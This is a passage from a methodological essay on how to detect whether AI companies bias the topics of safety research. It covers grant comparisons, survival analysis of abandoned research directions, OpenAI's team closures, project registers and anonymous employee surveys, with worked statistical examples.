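A funder that wants to protect a product may favour accurate research on other causes of the harm, a strategy known as industrial distraction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite fossil fuel companies that sponsored work on carbon footprints and firearm lobbies that emphasised mental health. They also count research on labels that discourage people from sharing undesirable posts, because it focuses on users rather than the platforms' design. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted this research.

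Accurate research of this kind can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a harm has two possible causes, a product's design and its users' behaviour. Each has a 50% chance of being present, independently of the other, and the harm occurs if at least one is. Once the harm has occurred, the chance that the design is a cause is 0.5 / 0.75, or 67%. If a sound study then shows that users' behaviour is a cause, the chance for design falls to 50%, even though the study contained no evidence about design. Another study, which nobody funded, might have shown that the design was also a cause.

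A company can create distraction through steering, by persuading a researcher to study users, or through selection, by funding a researcher who already does. Coders can detect distraction only if they record which cause of a harm each paper examines.

### Different evidence and different remedies

To detect steering, an investigator must look for changes in individual researchers' work after they receive funding. To detect selection, the investigator compares the recipients' earlier work with that of everyone who could have received funding, then checks whether the recipients' output grew. A study that tested only for steering would find nothing in the example of the 20 researchers, even though the topic's share rose by 15 percentage points.

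Contracts that let researchers choose their own questions could reduce steering, but they would do little about selection, because the funder chooses researchers who are already doing what it wants. Holman and Bruner make a similar point about guidelines that protect whistle-blowers and the freedom to publish.

Independent funding can make selection worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive scientists, the agency disproportionately funded those whose productivity came from industry money. The community did much better when the agency ignored industry-funded trials in judging applicants. An AI safety funder could similarly discount papers that relied on a company's money or computing power, although productive applicants would probably object.

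Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the rules for bringing drugs to market limit industry's influence by reducing the variety of approaches it can choose from. Reducing variety suits methods better than topics, because a field needs people who work on different questions.

### Following the same researchers over time

A within-researcher regression compares each person with themselves before and after they receive funding. For researcher *i* in year *t*:

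*share*(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *b*(*t*) + β × *funded*(*i*, *t*) + *error*(*i*, *t*)

Here *share* is the percentage of the researcher's papers that are on the topic, and *funded* is 1 in years with company funding and 0 in other years. The personal constant *a* accounts for differences in researchers' usual interest in the topic, and the year effect *b* accounts for changes in its popularity with everyone. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of funding. If there are only two years of data, and some researchers gain funding between them while the rest stay unfunded, β is the average change in *share* among those who gained funding minus the average change among the rest.

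The personal constant removes the influence of anything about a researcher that stays the same, such as doctoral training or a lifelong worry about catastrophe, so it also removes selection based on these traits. The year effect removes the influence of fashions that affect everyone equally. Neither removes the influence of other changes specific to a researcher that happen at about the time the funding starts or stops, such as a change of mind or new access to a model.

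Comparing a researcher's funded and unfunded years can mislead, as Winkle's career shows. Industry funded his research at first, but after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In a regression, his research would look friendlier to industry in the funded years, which could be mistaken for an effect of the funding, even though his research changed first and the companies stopped funding him because of it. Investigators should therefore check whether a researcher's topics had already begun to change in the years before funding started or stopped.

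Researchers whose funding status never changes, including those who have spent their whole careers at one developer, provide no direct evidence about β. Individual shares are also erratic, because someone who writes two papers a year can only have a share of 0%, 50% or 100% in that year. Combining several years helps.

### Comparing winners with narrowly rejected applicants

A better comparison group is people who applied for the same money and just missed it. They were interested enough in the topic to apply, and the reviewers thought them nearly as good. Suppose a company offers grants for research on a topic, with these invented results:

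| Group | Share on the topic before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Narrowly rejected applicants | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Non-applicants | 15% | 15% | 0 |

The estimated effect of winning is 10 − 6, or 4 points. Comparing winners with non-applicants after the grants gives a gap of 15 points. Five of those points existed before the grants, and six reflect a shift that the rejected applicants also made. The within-researcher regression would remove the five-point difference, but it would still give an effect of 10 points if it compared winners only with non-applicants.

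The estimate of 4 points depends on the assumption that, without the grants, the two groups of applicants would have changed by the same amount. It also depends on the assumption that reviewers did not use private knowledge of applicants' future plans to decide who fell on each side of the line. The other assumptions are that the rejected applicants did not get similar money elsewhere, that the winners did not influence the rejected applicants' work, and that being rejected did not itself affect anyone's choice of topic.

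Rejection affects applicants' careers. *Study*, a news article by Williams in *The Scientist*, describes research on an early-career grant in which applicants just below the funding cutoff won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it, partly because they were less likely to apply for other funding. If some rejected applicants stop publishing, those who still publish may no longer be comparable with the winners.

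In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) examined 21 calls for proposals from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, a non-profit funder. The calls attracted 1,234 applications between 2011 and 2018, of which 152 won funding. They used software to measure how closely the titles and abstracts of each scientist's papers resembled the text of the call, from five years before the call to five years after. They then matched applicants with similar scientists who had not applied, and winners with similar rejected applicants, but did not limit the rejected applicants to those who had narrowly missed funding.

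Rejected applicants moved 0.116 standard deviations further towards the call's topic than non-applicants did. Winners did not move significantly further than rejected applicants (the estimate was −0.016). This is like finding the six-point shift in the invented example without the extra four points.

Rejected applicants may change topics because writing an application gave them ideas and collaborators, or because they were already planning to move when they applied. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), the groups had similar trends before the funding calls, but that does not rule out plans that applicants made in the same year as a call. Mancuso and Broström say in the published version that they have not definitively separated the two explanations.

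If writing an application changes what people study, a company can bias the topics of researchers it never funds. The Swedish calls drew about eight applications for every grant, so this influence could reach many more researchers than the grants do. Comparing winners with losers would miss it, because it affects both groups.

AI safety programmes may also be too small for this method. Suppose the change in a researcher's topic share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An investigator would need about 390 winners and 390 narrowly rejected applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect at the 5% significance level. With 30 in each group, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 4 points would run from about −6 to 14. With 152 in each group, the effect would have to be at least about 6.4 points to have the same 80% chance of detection.

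For comparison, the $10 million multi-agent safety fund could pay for ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. Several funders could pool their records, but they would have to share rejected applicants' names and scores, which are usually confidential.

### What it costs to move a scientist

How much funding steers research depends partly on how willing scientists are to change topics for money. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated this willingness from applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes holds grant competitions for research on a narrow subject. He compared how scientists' decisions to apply varied with the money offered and with how closely the subject matched their earlier work.

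Scientists' choice of topic depended far more on similarity to their earlier work than on money. Expected funding had to increase about fourfold to move a scientist by one standard deviation of topic similarity, which is a small change. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers explains, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine and testing a vaccine against an HIV-like virus, both in monkeys. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of such a move at an extra $1 million a year. In a later article, Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change in direction, which is more than the NIH's common grants provide.

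These figures suggest that selection is usually cheaper than steering. A company that wants more research on a topic can fund people who already study it, instead of paying others to abandon their equipment and knowledge. But the figures may be too high for AI safety. Biomedical scientists often need machines that each cost more than $100,000, while language model researchers may be able to change topics and keep the same computers. Doctoral students have less knowledge to abandon, and a company can assign a new project to an employee.

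Myers found some steering. He compared scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. This differs from the Swedish result, perhaps because rejected applicants in Sweden found other ways to pursue their proposals. Because the effects of funding can fade, a study should follow researchers long enough to learn whether any change lasts.

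### When companies influence the comparison group

All these comparisons assume that company money does not affect the comparison group. If it does, the group is contaminated, and the measured effect will usually be too small. Suppose that without company influence, 20% of papers would concern a certain harm. Company influence reduces the share to 10% in company-funded research and 14% in independent research. Comparing the two gives a gap of 4 percentage points. If each group writes half the papers, the field's overall share has fallen from 20% to 12%, so the actual bias is minus 8 points.

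Companies can influence independent AI safety research without funding it. A developer that releases a model's weights but no records of its use makes research on the model's internals easy and research on its users hard. If a company publishes a benchmark, other researchers can write papers about improving the scores, which may be easier than inventing a test for a neglected problem. Students who hope to work for a developer have a reason to choose topics it hires for, years before it pays them.

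Citations can also spread a company's preferences. In the heart research, the quick method gradually became the default even for scientists without industry funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that the same could happen in technology research, where new studies often copy the designs of earlier ones.

The biomedical study *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* looked for this kind of indirect influence in 95,415 articles published between 1999 and 2018 in the 30 health and biomedical journals with the highest impact factors. The researchers mapped which institutions most often wrote papers together and which terms appeared most often in titles, keywords and abstracts. They reasoned that a university with ties to both a drug company and other universities could pass the company's priorities on to institutions that had no dealings with it.

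Roche, Merck, Novartis, AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline were among the 200 most prominent institutions in the first ten years. About 40% of the most frequent terms concerned molecular biology and 15% concerned cancer, while only 1% concerned the pathogens and carriers behind recent epidemics. The journals also prioritized research on drug treatments over research on social and environmental causes of disease.

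This is good evidence that companies and leading universities belong to the same research network, which concentrates on certain subjects. It is weaker evidence that the companies caused the concentration. Company and university researchers who write papers together can influence each other's priorities, as the study acknowledges, and scientists may favour molecular biology because its methods work well. The map of institutions also does not show what the journals would have published without the companies.

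An investigator in AI safety could also test whether a topic's share of independent papers rises after a company releases a benchmark on it, compared with similar topics for which nobody released one. Another test is to group independent researchers by their distance from companies: those who have written papers with company-funded authors, those who have written with those authors' colleagues, and those with no such link. If indirect influence is strong, the nearest researchers' topics should most closely resemble the companies' portfolio. But people also choose collaborators who share their interests, so the investigator would need to check whether the resemblance began before the collaboration.

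Researchers with the least connection to a funder are probably the least affected by its funding, but they may also differ most from funded researchers in expertise, access and beliefs. For example, the topics chosen by a philosopher who has never used a company's model are poor evidence of what an engineer at that company would have studied with other funding.

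## Tracking research directions that are abandoned

Looking for research that a company started and then dropped means comparing the company with its own past, so it depends less on finding researchers the company has not influenced. If a company published two papers on addictive use of chatbots, reported worrying results and never returned to the subject, that would deserve a closer look even if nobody else had studied it. But research stops for many reasons, and outsiders usually see only that the papers have stopped.

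### Defining a direction and its end

The definition of a research direction has to rest on countable features, so that two people working from the same papers arrive at the same list of directions. One workable definition is a series of two or more papers on the same narrow topic, where each later paper cites an earlier one and shares an author with it. The direction begins with the first paper, and it ends with the last if the team publishes no successor within a set period, such as 24 months.

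It matters whether a follow-up shares an author with the original paper, because a follow-up by a rival laboratory shows that research on the topic continues but not that the company still studies it. If the authors leave for a university and continue the work there, the direction has ended at the company, and the investigator should record that it moved.

A direction counts as abandoned after a set period without new papers. A short period makes slow projects look abandoned, while a long one delays the study. The investigator can choose the length by measuring the gaps between papers in directions that continued. If 95% of those gaps were under 24 months, a 24-month period would produce a false ending at about one gap in twenty, and a direction with four gaps would have a 19% chance of looking abandoned at least once. New publication rules can also cause false endings. When a company starts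 holding papers back for six months, as Google DeepMind reportedly did with some of its work, the gap between the last paper before the change and the first one after it grows by six months.

### How quickly directions end

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, also works for research directions. Its basic quantity is the hazard. Counting years from each direction's first paper:

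hazard in year *t* = directions that end in year *t* / directions still active at the start of year *t*

Multiplying (1 − hazard) over successive years gives the share of directions that last beyond a given age.

If a direction counts as abandoned after 24 months without a paper, data collected in October 2026 can show only which directions had ended by October 2024. A direction with a later paper was still active at that cutoff, and its end date is not yet known. Statisticians call such a case censored. The investigator counts it as active up to the cutoff and then removes it from the table without recording an ending.

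Here is an invented company that began 40 directions before the cutoff:

| Year of a direction's life | Active at the start | Ended | Censored at the end of the year | Hazard | Share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8 | 7 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 8 | 20% | 64% |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 25% | 48% |

An estimated 52% of directions end within three years. Counting the 15 directions censored in the first two years as survivors would lower the estimate to 40% (16 of 40). Counting them as endings because their teams had been quiet lately would raise it to 78% (31 of 40), and a company that had recently started many projects would seem to be abandoning research on a large scale.

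Censoring is a serious problem in AI safety because the field is young. More than half of Silva's safety papers date from 2025, so most directions have hardly had time to end. The calculation also assumes that new directions will end at the same rate as old ones. That may be wrong if a company has become more commercial since the old ones started, so the hazard is worth estimating separately for directions that started in different years.

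### A falling share is not the same as abandonment

Measuring a topic's share of papers is much easier than tracing individual research directions, but a falling share doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have abandoned anything. If 9 of a field's 50 papers deal with a topic one year and 10 of 1,000 do five years later, the share falls from 18% to 1%, even though researchers are publishing one more paper on the topic than before.

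In Silva's data, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of papers on it rose from 6 to 8, as the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. Work on interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% to 32.5% of the total, while growing from 19 papers to about 417. Both shares fell because other topics grew faster. Robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%, which Silva links to the spread of chatbots.

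The starting shares are also very uncertain. Silva marks years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. With only 34 papers, the 95% interval around a share of 17.6% runs from about 8% to 34%. A second language model that re-sorted a sample put 85% of the papers in the same broad group. One or two sorting mistakes would noticeably change a count of 6 or 8 papers.

A falling share can be a sign of topic bias even if nobody has abandoned the topic. Teams can also abandon a topic while its paper count holds steady. For example, the teams behind the 6 papers in 2020 may all have left the topic, and different teams may have written the 8 in 2025. Silva counted papers without tracking teams or separating companies from universities, so the counts can't show whether a company dropped either topic.

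Conference papers are also a poor record of some directions companies have pursued. Over the six years, Silva found only three papers on model organisms and two on control. An investigator who used only these conferences might conclude that a company had never begun a research direction when it was publishing that work on its own website.

### Why directions end

Once an investigator has found a real ending, there are at least six possible explanations for it:

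| Reason | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|
| The team solved the problem | Other researchers use the result as a standard tool |
| The approach failed | A paper with negative results, or other teams giving up at about the same time |
| The work became part of a product | Product documents describe the method, and its authors join product teams |
| The work continues in secret | The authors stay but publish little, and the company still advertises for people with their skills |
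| The staff left | The same authors publish successors from new employers |
| The company found the topic commercially unwelcome | The authors stay but change topic, while outsiders continue the work |

Different reasons for abandoning a research direction can leave similar evidence. Researchers who stay at an organization but change topic may have been told to stop, or they may have had a better idea. Failed work often leaves no evidence, because few researchers write up what didn't work. If people with no product to protect also drop the topic, failure becomes a more likely explanation, as with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's move away from agent foundations.

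A direction can also be abandoned for several reasons at once. Researchers may leave because a company has refused them computing power, in which case "the staff left" doesn't explain why the direction ended. Companies absorb only the topics useful to them into products, so absorption is not a neutral reason either.

### A comparison that cannot decide

If commercial interests cause companies to abandon research, companies should drop unwelcome topics more often than useful ones. But unwelcome topics may be harder to study, and everyone may drop them more often. The investigator therefore needs the same comparison among independent researchers. Blind coders would first rate each topic as unwelcome or useful to a developer, and the investigator would follow every direction for the same length of time. With 20 directions in each group, the results might look like this:

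| | Unwelcome topics that ended | Useful topics that ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 30 points |
| Elsewhere | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 15 points |

Companies show an excess of 30 − 15, or 15 percentage points. Where *p* is the share of directions that ended in each of the four groups, the 95% interval extends on either side of the excess by:

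1.96 × √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / 20) = 1.96 × √(0.8375 / 20) ≈ 0.40

The interval runs from about −25 to +55 points, so the data are compatible both with companies dropping unwelcome research on a huge scale and with companies continuing it unusually often.

More data would help, but an investigator would need about 290 directions in each group, or nearly 1,200 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 15 points. The 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues found could make up at most 40 directions of two papers each.

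A few classification errors could also erase the result. If three of the ten unwelcome directions that seemed to end at companies had continued in secret, the abandonment rate for these topics at companies would be 7 of 20, or 35%. The difference between unwelcome and useful topics at companies would then be 15 points, the same as elsewhere.

### The Superalignment team

Individual cases are important because statistics are unlikely to settle the question soon. OpenAI has closed several teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI, and former staff have talked about some of the closures.

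OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more* quotes the company as saying that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that, according to the company, this change had begun weeks earlier.

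Leike said that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% and that senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One said OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant a steady amount each year or very little until the fourth year.

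These accounts suggest that OpenAI deprived a research direction of resources, but the motive is less clear. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. They thought the team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. If so, internal politics may explain the shortage better than the topic's commercial value does. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start, which fits the commercial explanation better. Kahn does not report how often managers rejected similar requests from other teams. If chips were scarce for everyone, the refusals would be weaker evidence of bias against this topic.

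Part of the work seems to have continued in a different form. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by describing an approach that, in Kahn's summary, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. The company's own account therefore describes a change in its research portfolio, which Altman and Brockman justified on scientific grounds, arguing that practical experience would show how to proceed.

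Fortune (2024) reported in August an estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that only about 16 of the company's roughly 30 researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level abilities) remained. He thought the others had given up one by one. If he is right, OpenAI could have lost a research direction without anyone deciding to end it.

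People who spoke out may not be typical of those who left. Kahn reports that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the paperwork. Still, some people with relevant knowledge probably kept quiet, and Kahn's sources all spoke anonymously.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

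The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving, and the team broke up. According to Fortune (2024), he complained of increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish. Brundage's own account, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, is milder. He considers some limits reasonable and had helped write the company's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased and felt he had already given OpenAI much of the advice he had to offer.

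Brundage's account of leaving OpenAI is first-hand evidence that publication rules can lead a researcher to leave a company and take the topics he cares about with him. It does not show that OpenAI had banned any topic. His teams had already published there on one of the subjects he planned to study after leaving, the regulation of advanced AI, even though a developer might find that subject unwelcome.

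The team's economic researchers moved to a group under the company's chief economist, and its other members joined various teams, as Quartz also reported. Brundage was helping transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team led by Joshua Achiam.

Altman had announced the mission alignment team on 25 September 2024. By early 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it too, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team* reports that the company called the team a support function that helped employees and the public understand its mission, and said the work would continue across the organisation. If that description is accurate, the closure is weak evidence about research topics, except for the projects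 that came from AGI Readiness. Achiam had left by August 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

A project that began in AGI Readiness could therefore have passed through Mission Alignment to a third team in less than two years. Someone tracking teams would count two endings, while someone tracking papers might find that the project never stopped, or that it ended at the first transfer. Brundage does not name the projects, so outsiders can't check what happened to them.

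### When is a team closed?

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also shut its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeats the report. OpenAI denied it, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) points out that it is not disputed that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate areas such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says its research leaders in these areas report to its head of safety. The company had already merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

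For topic bias, the number of people still studying the team's questions and the computing power they have matter more than whether the team still exists. Axios noted in 2024 that Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety teams, and that all these companies said safety work was better spread throughout the organisation. Critics replied that a dedicated team was the best way to secure resources for safety work.

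This disagreement is partly testable. Former team members who stay at the company should keep publishing on their old topics if the companies are right, and do so less often if the critics are right. An investigator could compare members' papers from the two years before a closure with those from the two years after, leaving out the first six months after the closure because papers already in progress would still be coming out. The two years after Superalignment's closure ended by May 2026, and the two years after AGI Readiness's closure end this month. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

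Knowing how often OpenAI closes teams unrelated to safety would also help. The Indian Express reports that the company considers such reorganisations common at a fast-moving firm. If OpenAI dissolves product teams just as often, the list of closed safety teams is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it appears.

### A register of projects

A public register of research projects would remove much of the guesswork in tracking abandoned work. Medicine already has registers for clinical trials. Drug companies used to publish only some of the trials they ran, so outsiders could not tell how many had started. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government register that opened in 2000, lists trials and their status, and asks sponsors to explain why a trial stopped early. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling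 patients. Some sponsors still register late or fail to report results, but readers can at least see that a trial existed.

A register of AI safety projects could record each project's research question, start date, staff and computing budget, and later its end date and the reason it ended. This would let researchers distinguish projects that had ended from those that continued in secret. The register would also include projects that ended before producing a paper, which researchers cannot find by studying publications.

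Leaving out those early endings could hide a large difference between topics. Suppose a company starts 12 projects on addictive use and 12 on accuracy. Before any are ready to publish, it closes nine of the projects on addictive use and three of those on accuracy. The remaining projects all publish papers steadily. A survival analysis of the papers would show that the company had abandoned nothing, while a register would show that it had closed 75% of its projects on addictive use and 25% of those on accuracy.

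Registration would be harder in AI safety than in medicine. A clinical trial has a fixed plan, whereas an AI researcher may change the question within a week, so a register would need a minimum project size, such as three people working for three months. Companies would object to revealing their plans to competitors, but they could deposit entries with an independent body that published them after two years. Even then, a company could describe projects vaguely or give "changed priorities" as the reason for every closure. It could also avoid starting unwelcome projects, which would then never appear in the register.

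Medical journals could enforce registration because drug companies wanted to publish in them. AI developers can post research on their own websites, so a register would probably need backing from a government, or from customers and investors who insisted on it.

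## Surveying researchers' own priorities against their employers'

A company's employees may know about projects it decided not to start, which would leave no papers or register entries. An investigator can ask about these projects in a private survey.

### Two allocations of 100 points

Each researcher divides 100 points among a fixed list of topics twice. The first time, they divide the company's safety research as they would choose. The second time, they divide it as they believe the company does. The gap between the two allocations is half the sum of the absolute differences:

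gap = ½ × Σ |own points − employer's points|

The formula halves the sum because each point that moves from one topic to another would otherwise count twice. Suppose a researcher gives these answers:

| Topic | Researcher's choice | Employer's choice | Employer minus researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Resisting misuse | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Deceptive models | 20 | 15 | −5 |
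| Effects on users | 20 | 5 | −15 |

The absolute differences add up to 40 points, and the gap is half that, or 20 points. The employer would have to move a fifth of its research to match the researcher's wishes.

The gap doesn't show which topics the employer favours, so an investigator should also report the average difference for each topic. If the employer had chosen 10, 30, 40 and 20 points, the gap would also be 20, but the employer would be favouring research on deceptive models over research that makes its products more useful. Averaging also cancels out opposing preferences. If one employee wants to move 20 points from misuse to deception and a colleague wants the reverse, their differences average to zero, although each has a gap of 20. The average differences are more useful for detecting topic bias, because bias is a property of the whole portfolio. The average gap is closer to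 a measure of how much the staff disagree with management.

Careless answers also increase the gap, since it can't be negative. Few people give exactly the same numbers when they answer the same question twice. To estimate this error, the investigator can ask some respondents to repeat one of the allocations at the end of the survey.

The survey must make clear that the question is about the company's research, not the respondent's own job. An interpretability researcher may want to keep doing interpretability while thinking the company does too much of it. Respondents should assume the same budget, staff and models for their preferred allocation as for the company's current one, or the gap between the two will partly reflect a wish for more resources. They may also be wrong about what the company does, so it helps to check their answers against safety headcounts where a company provides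 them.

### Scientists who wanted more freedom

The best-known survey of this kind comes from Fast Grants, a programme that Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu started in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research quickly. It raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants that year. The founders later surveyed recipients and reported the results in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, published by a16z. If they could spend their existing funding without constraints, 78% of respondents said they would change their research programme "a lot". 81% said their research would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that other people consider unlikely.

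Later accounts describe the question differently. *Nature*'s news article *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021) and the writer Asparouhova both refer to "unconstrained, permanent funding". This matters because permanent funding offers security as well as freedom. A scientist who never had to apply for another grant might try riskier experiments even if no funder had ever cared which topic they studied.

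The *Nature* article reports 81 respondents. A random sample of that size would give a 95% interval of about 69% to 87% around the 78% figure, but these respondents were not a random sample of scientists. They all ran their own laboratories or research programmes, were already working on COVID-19, and had recently received money from the people surveying them, who were also arguing that traditional funders were too restrictive.

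Scientists may also misjudge what they would have done in other circumstances. In the same survey, 64% said their project would not have happened without a Fast Grant, but the program's founders thought most of them might eventually have found the money elsewhere.

The 78% is a poor estimate of what AI company employees would say. A laboratory head chooses a project and then looks for a grant to pay for it, whereas an employee may have agreed by contract to work on whatever the company needs. The answer "a lot" also doesn't measure how much research would move or to which topics. The survey is still a useful warning, because much of the criticism in it concerned the NIH, a public funder with no product to protect. If scientists feel this constrained by public funding, a large gap between employees' priorities and their company's doesn't by itself show that commercial interests are responsible.

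### Randomising the grant

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used a survey experiment to study how a grant's size and length affect research. They emailed 131,672 American professors, of whom 4,388 (3.3%) completed the survey, and analysed the answers of 4,175. They asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant to spend on any research project, and to name the two most important changes it would allow. They randomly varied the grant's size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years.

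The most popular answer was enlarging ongoing projects (61%), followed by pursuing riskier ones (53%). Only 33% chose projects less related to their current work, compared with the 62% of Fast Grants recipients who would work outside their field. Differences in the questions' wording could explain much of this gap. Myers and Tham's respondents had to pick exactly two of five options, while the Fast Grants respondents could evidently give several answers. The professors were also imagining extra money, not fewer restrictions on the money they had.

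Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to try new directions. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic amount, about 15% to 30%, changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who seeks it more than what recipients do with it.

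This fits the earlier evidence that selection is often easier than steering, but it provides little evidence about whether a company steers its employees' choice of topic. The imaginary grants had no preferred topic, and a manager can reassign an employee mid-project. Few employees have anything like tenure, so a company's promise of several years of freedom might not make them bolder.

For a company survey, the random assignment would be more useful than the results. An investigator could ask half of a company's researchers, chosen at random, how they would use two years of funding from their employer, and ask the other half how they would use the same funding from a foundation with nothing to sell. If the foundation group gave more points to effects on users, that would suggest that the employer's interests influence what staff feel able to study, although the answers would still be about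 a hypothetical situation.

Because their response rate was low, Myers and Tham randomly varied the incentives and reminders to estimate whether people who are reluctant to answer surveys have different preferences. The completion rate rose from about 1.9% among people who got neither to 4.5% among those who got the most. They also compared the salaries professors reported with public records and found a correlation of about 0.75.

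Non-response could matter more at an AI company, because angry employees may be more likely to respond and frightened ones less likely. Suppose 100 of a company's 400 researchers respond, and on average they think the company gives research on user effects 15 points too few. If the other 300 think the company's allocation is right, the average shortfall across all 400 is only 3.75 points.

### Anonymity

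Employees who admit that their company avoids a subject may risk their careers, and earlier disputes over OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's contracts suggest that some would also fear legal trouble. The Hill reported on a letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns publicly.

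In a small workforce, people can be identified even if a survey leaves off their names. If a safety team has 30 members, the answers "joined in 2023", "works on interpretability" and "based in London" may identify one person. A university could run the survey, ask only for broad categories, and refuse to publish results for groups of fewer than ten. To stop people from answering twice or pretending to be employees, a separate organisation could give each employee a single-use code without recording who received which one.

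Some respondents won't trust these promises. Two other methods protect them even from the investigator, who can't tell what any individual's answer means.

### Randomised response

In randomised response, each person uses a die or a similar device to decide whether to tell the truth. Suppose the question is whether they have dropped a research idea because it might embarrass the company. They roll the die where nobody else can see it. On a 1 they say "yes" whatever the truth, on a 6 they say "no", and on any other number they answer honestly. A manager who learns that someone said "yes" can't tell whether they answered honestly or rolled a 1.

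The investigator can still estimate the percentage of people for whom the true answer is yes. If *p* is the probability that the die calls for an honest answer and *c* is the probability that it forces a "yes":

share who say yes = *c* + *p* × true share

true share = (share who say yes − *c*) / *p*

Here *c* is 1/6 and *p* is 2/3. If 60 of 200 people (30%) say yes, the estimated true share is (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20%. Someone who said yes would then have a 56% chance of having really dropped an idea.

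Protecting respondents' privacy makes the estimate less precise. The 95% margin of error around the 20% estimate is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 5.5 if all 200 people had answered a direct question honestly. Matching the precision of the direct question would take about three times as many respondents.

The method also depends on people following the die, and someone whose true answer is "no" may be reluctant to say "yes" to an embarrassing question when the die requires it. If a quarter of the respondents in the example said "no" regardless, only 22.5% would say "yes", and the estimate would fall from 20% to about 9%. Randomised response suits yes-or-no questions better than two full allocations, so an investigator might ask whether the respondent would move at least 20 points from one topic to another.

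### The list experiment

A list experiment protects people by asking them only for a count. The investigator randomly divides the staff into two groups and shows one group four harmless statements, such as "I have worked at a university" and "I cycle to work". The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My manager has discouraged me from studying a harm of our products". Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, without saying which. The difference between the groups' averages is an estimate of how many people the sensitive statement applies to:

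estimated share = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If the averages are 2.2 and 2.0, the estimate is 20%. The answers to the harmless statements vary a lot from person to person, however, and this makes the estimate very imprecise. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

With 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 0.2, or 20 percentage points. An estimate of 20% would therefore be compatible with a true share anywhere from 0% to 40% of the staff. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 3,100 people in each group, far more safety researchers than any AI company employs. Surveying an entire workforce of 400 would not solve the problem, because most of the error comes from randomly dividing people into groups.

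Choosing harmless statements that tend not to be true of the same people would make the counts less variable. Halving the standard deviation would reduce the margin to roughly 10 points. Fewer people would also have to answer "five", which reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them.

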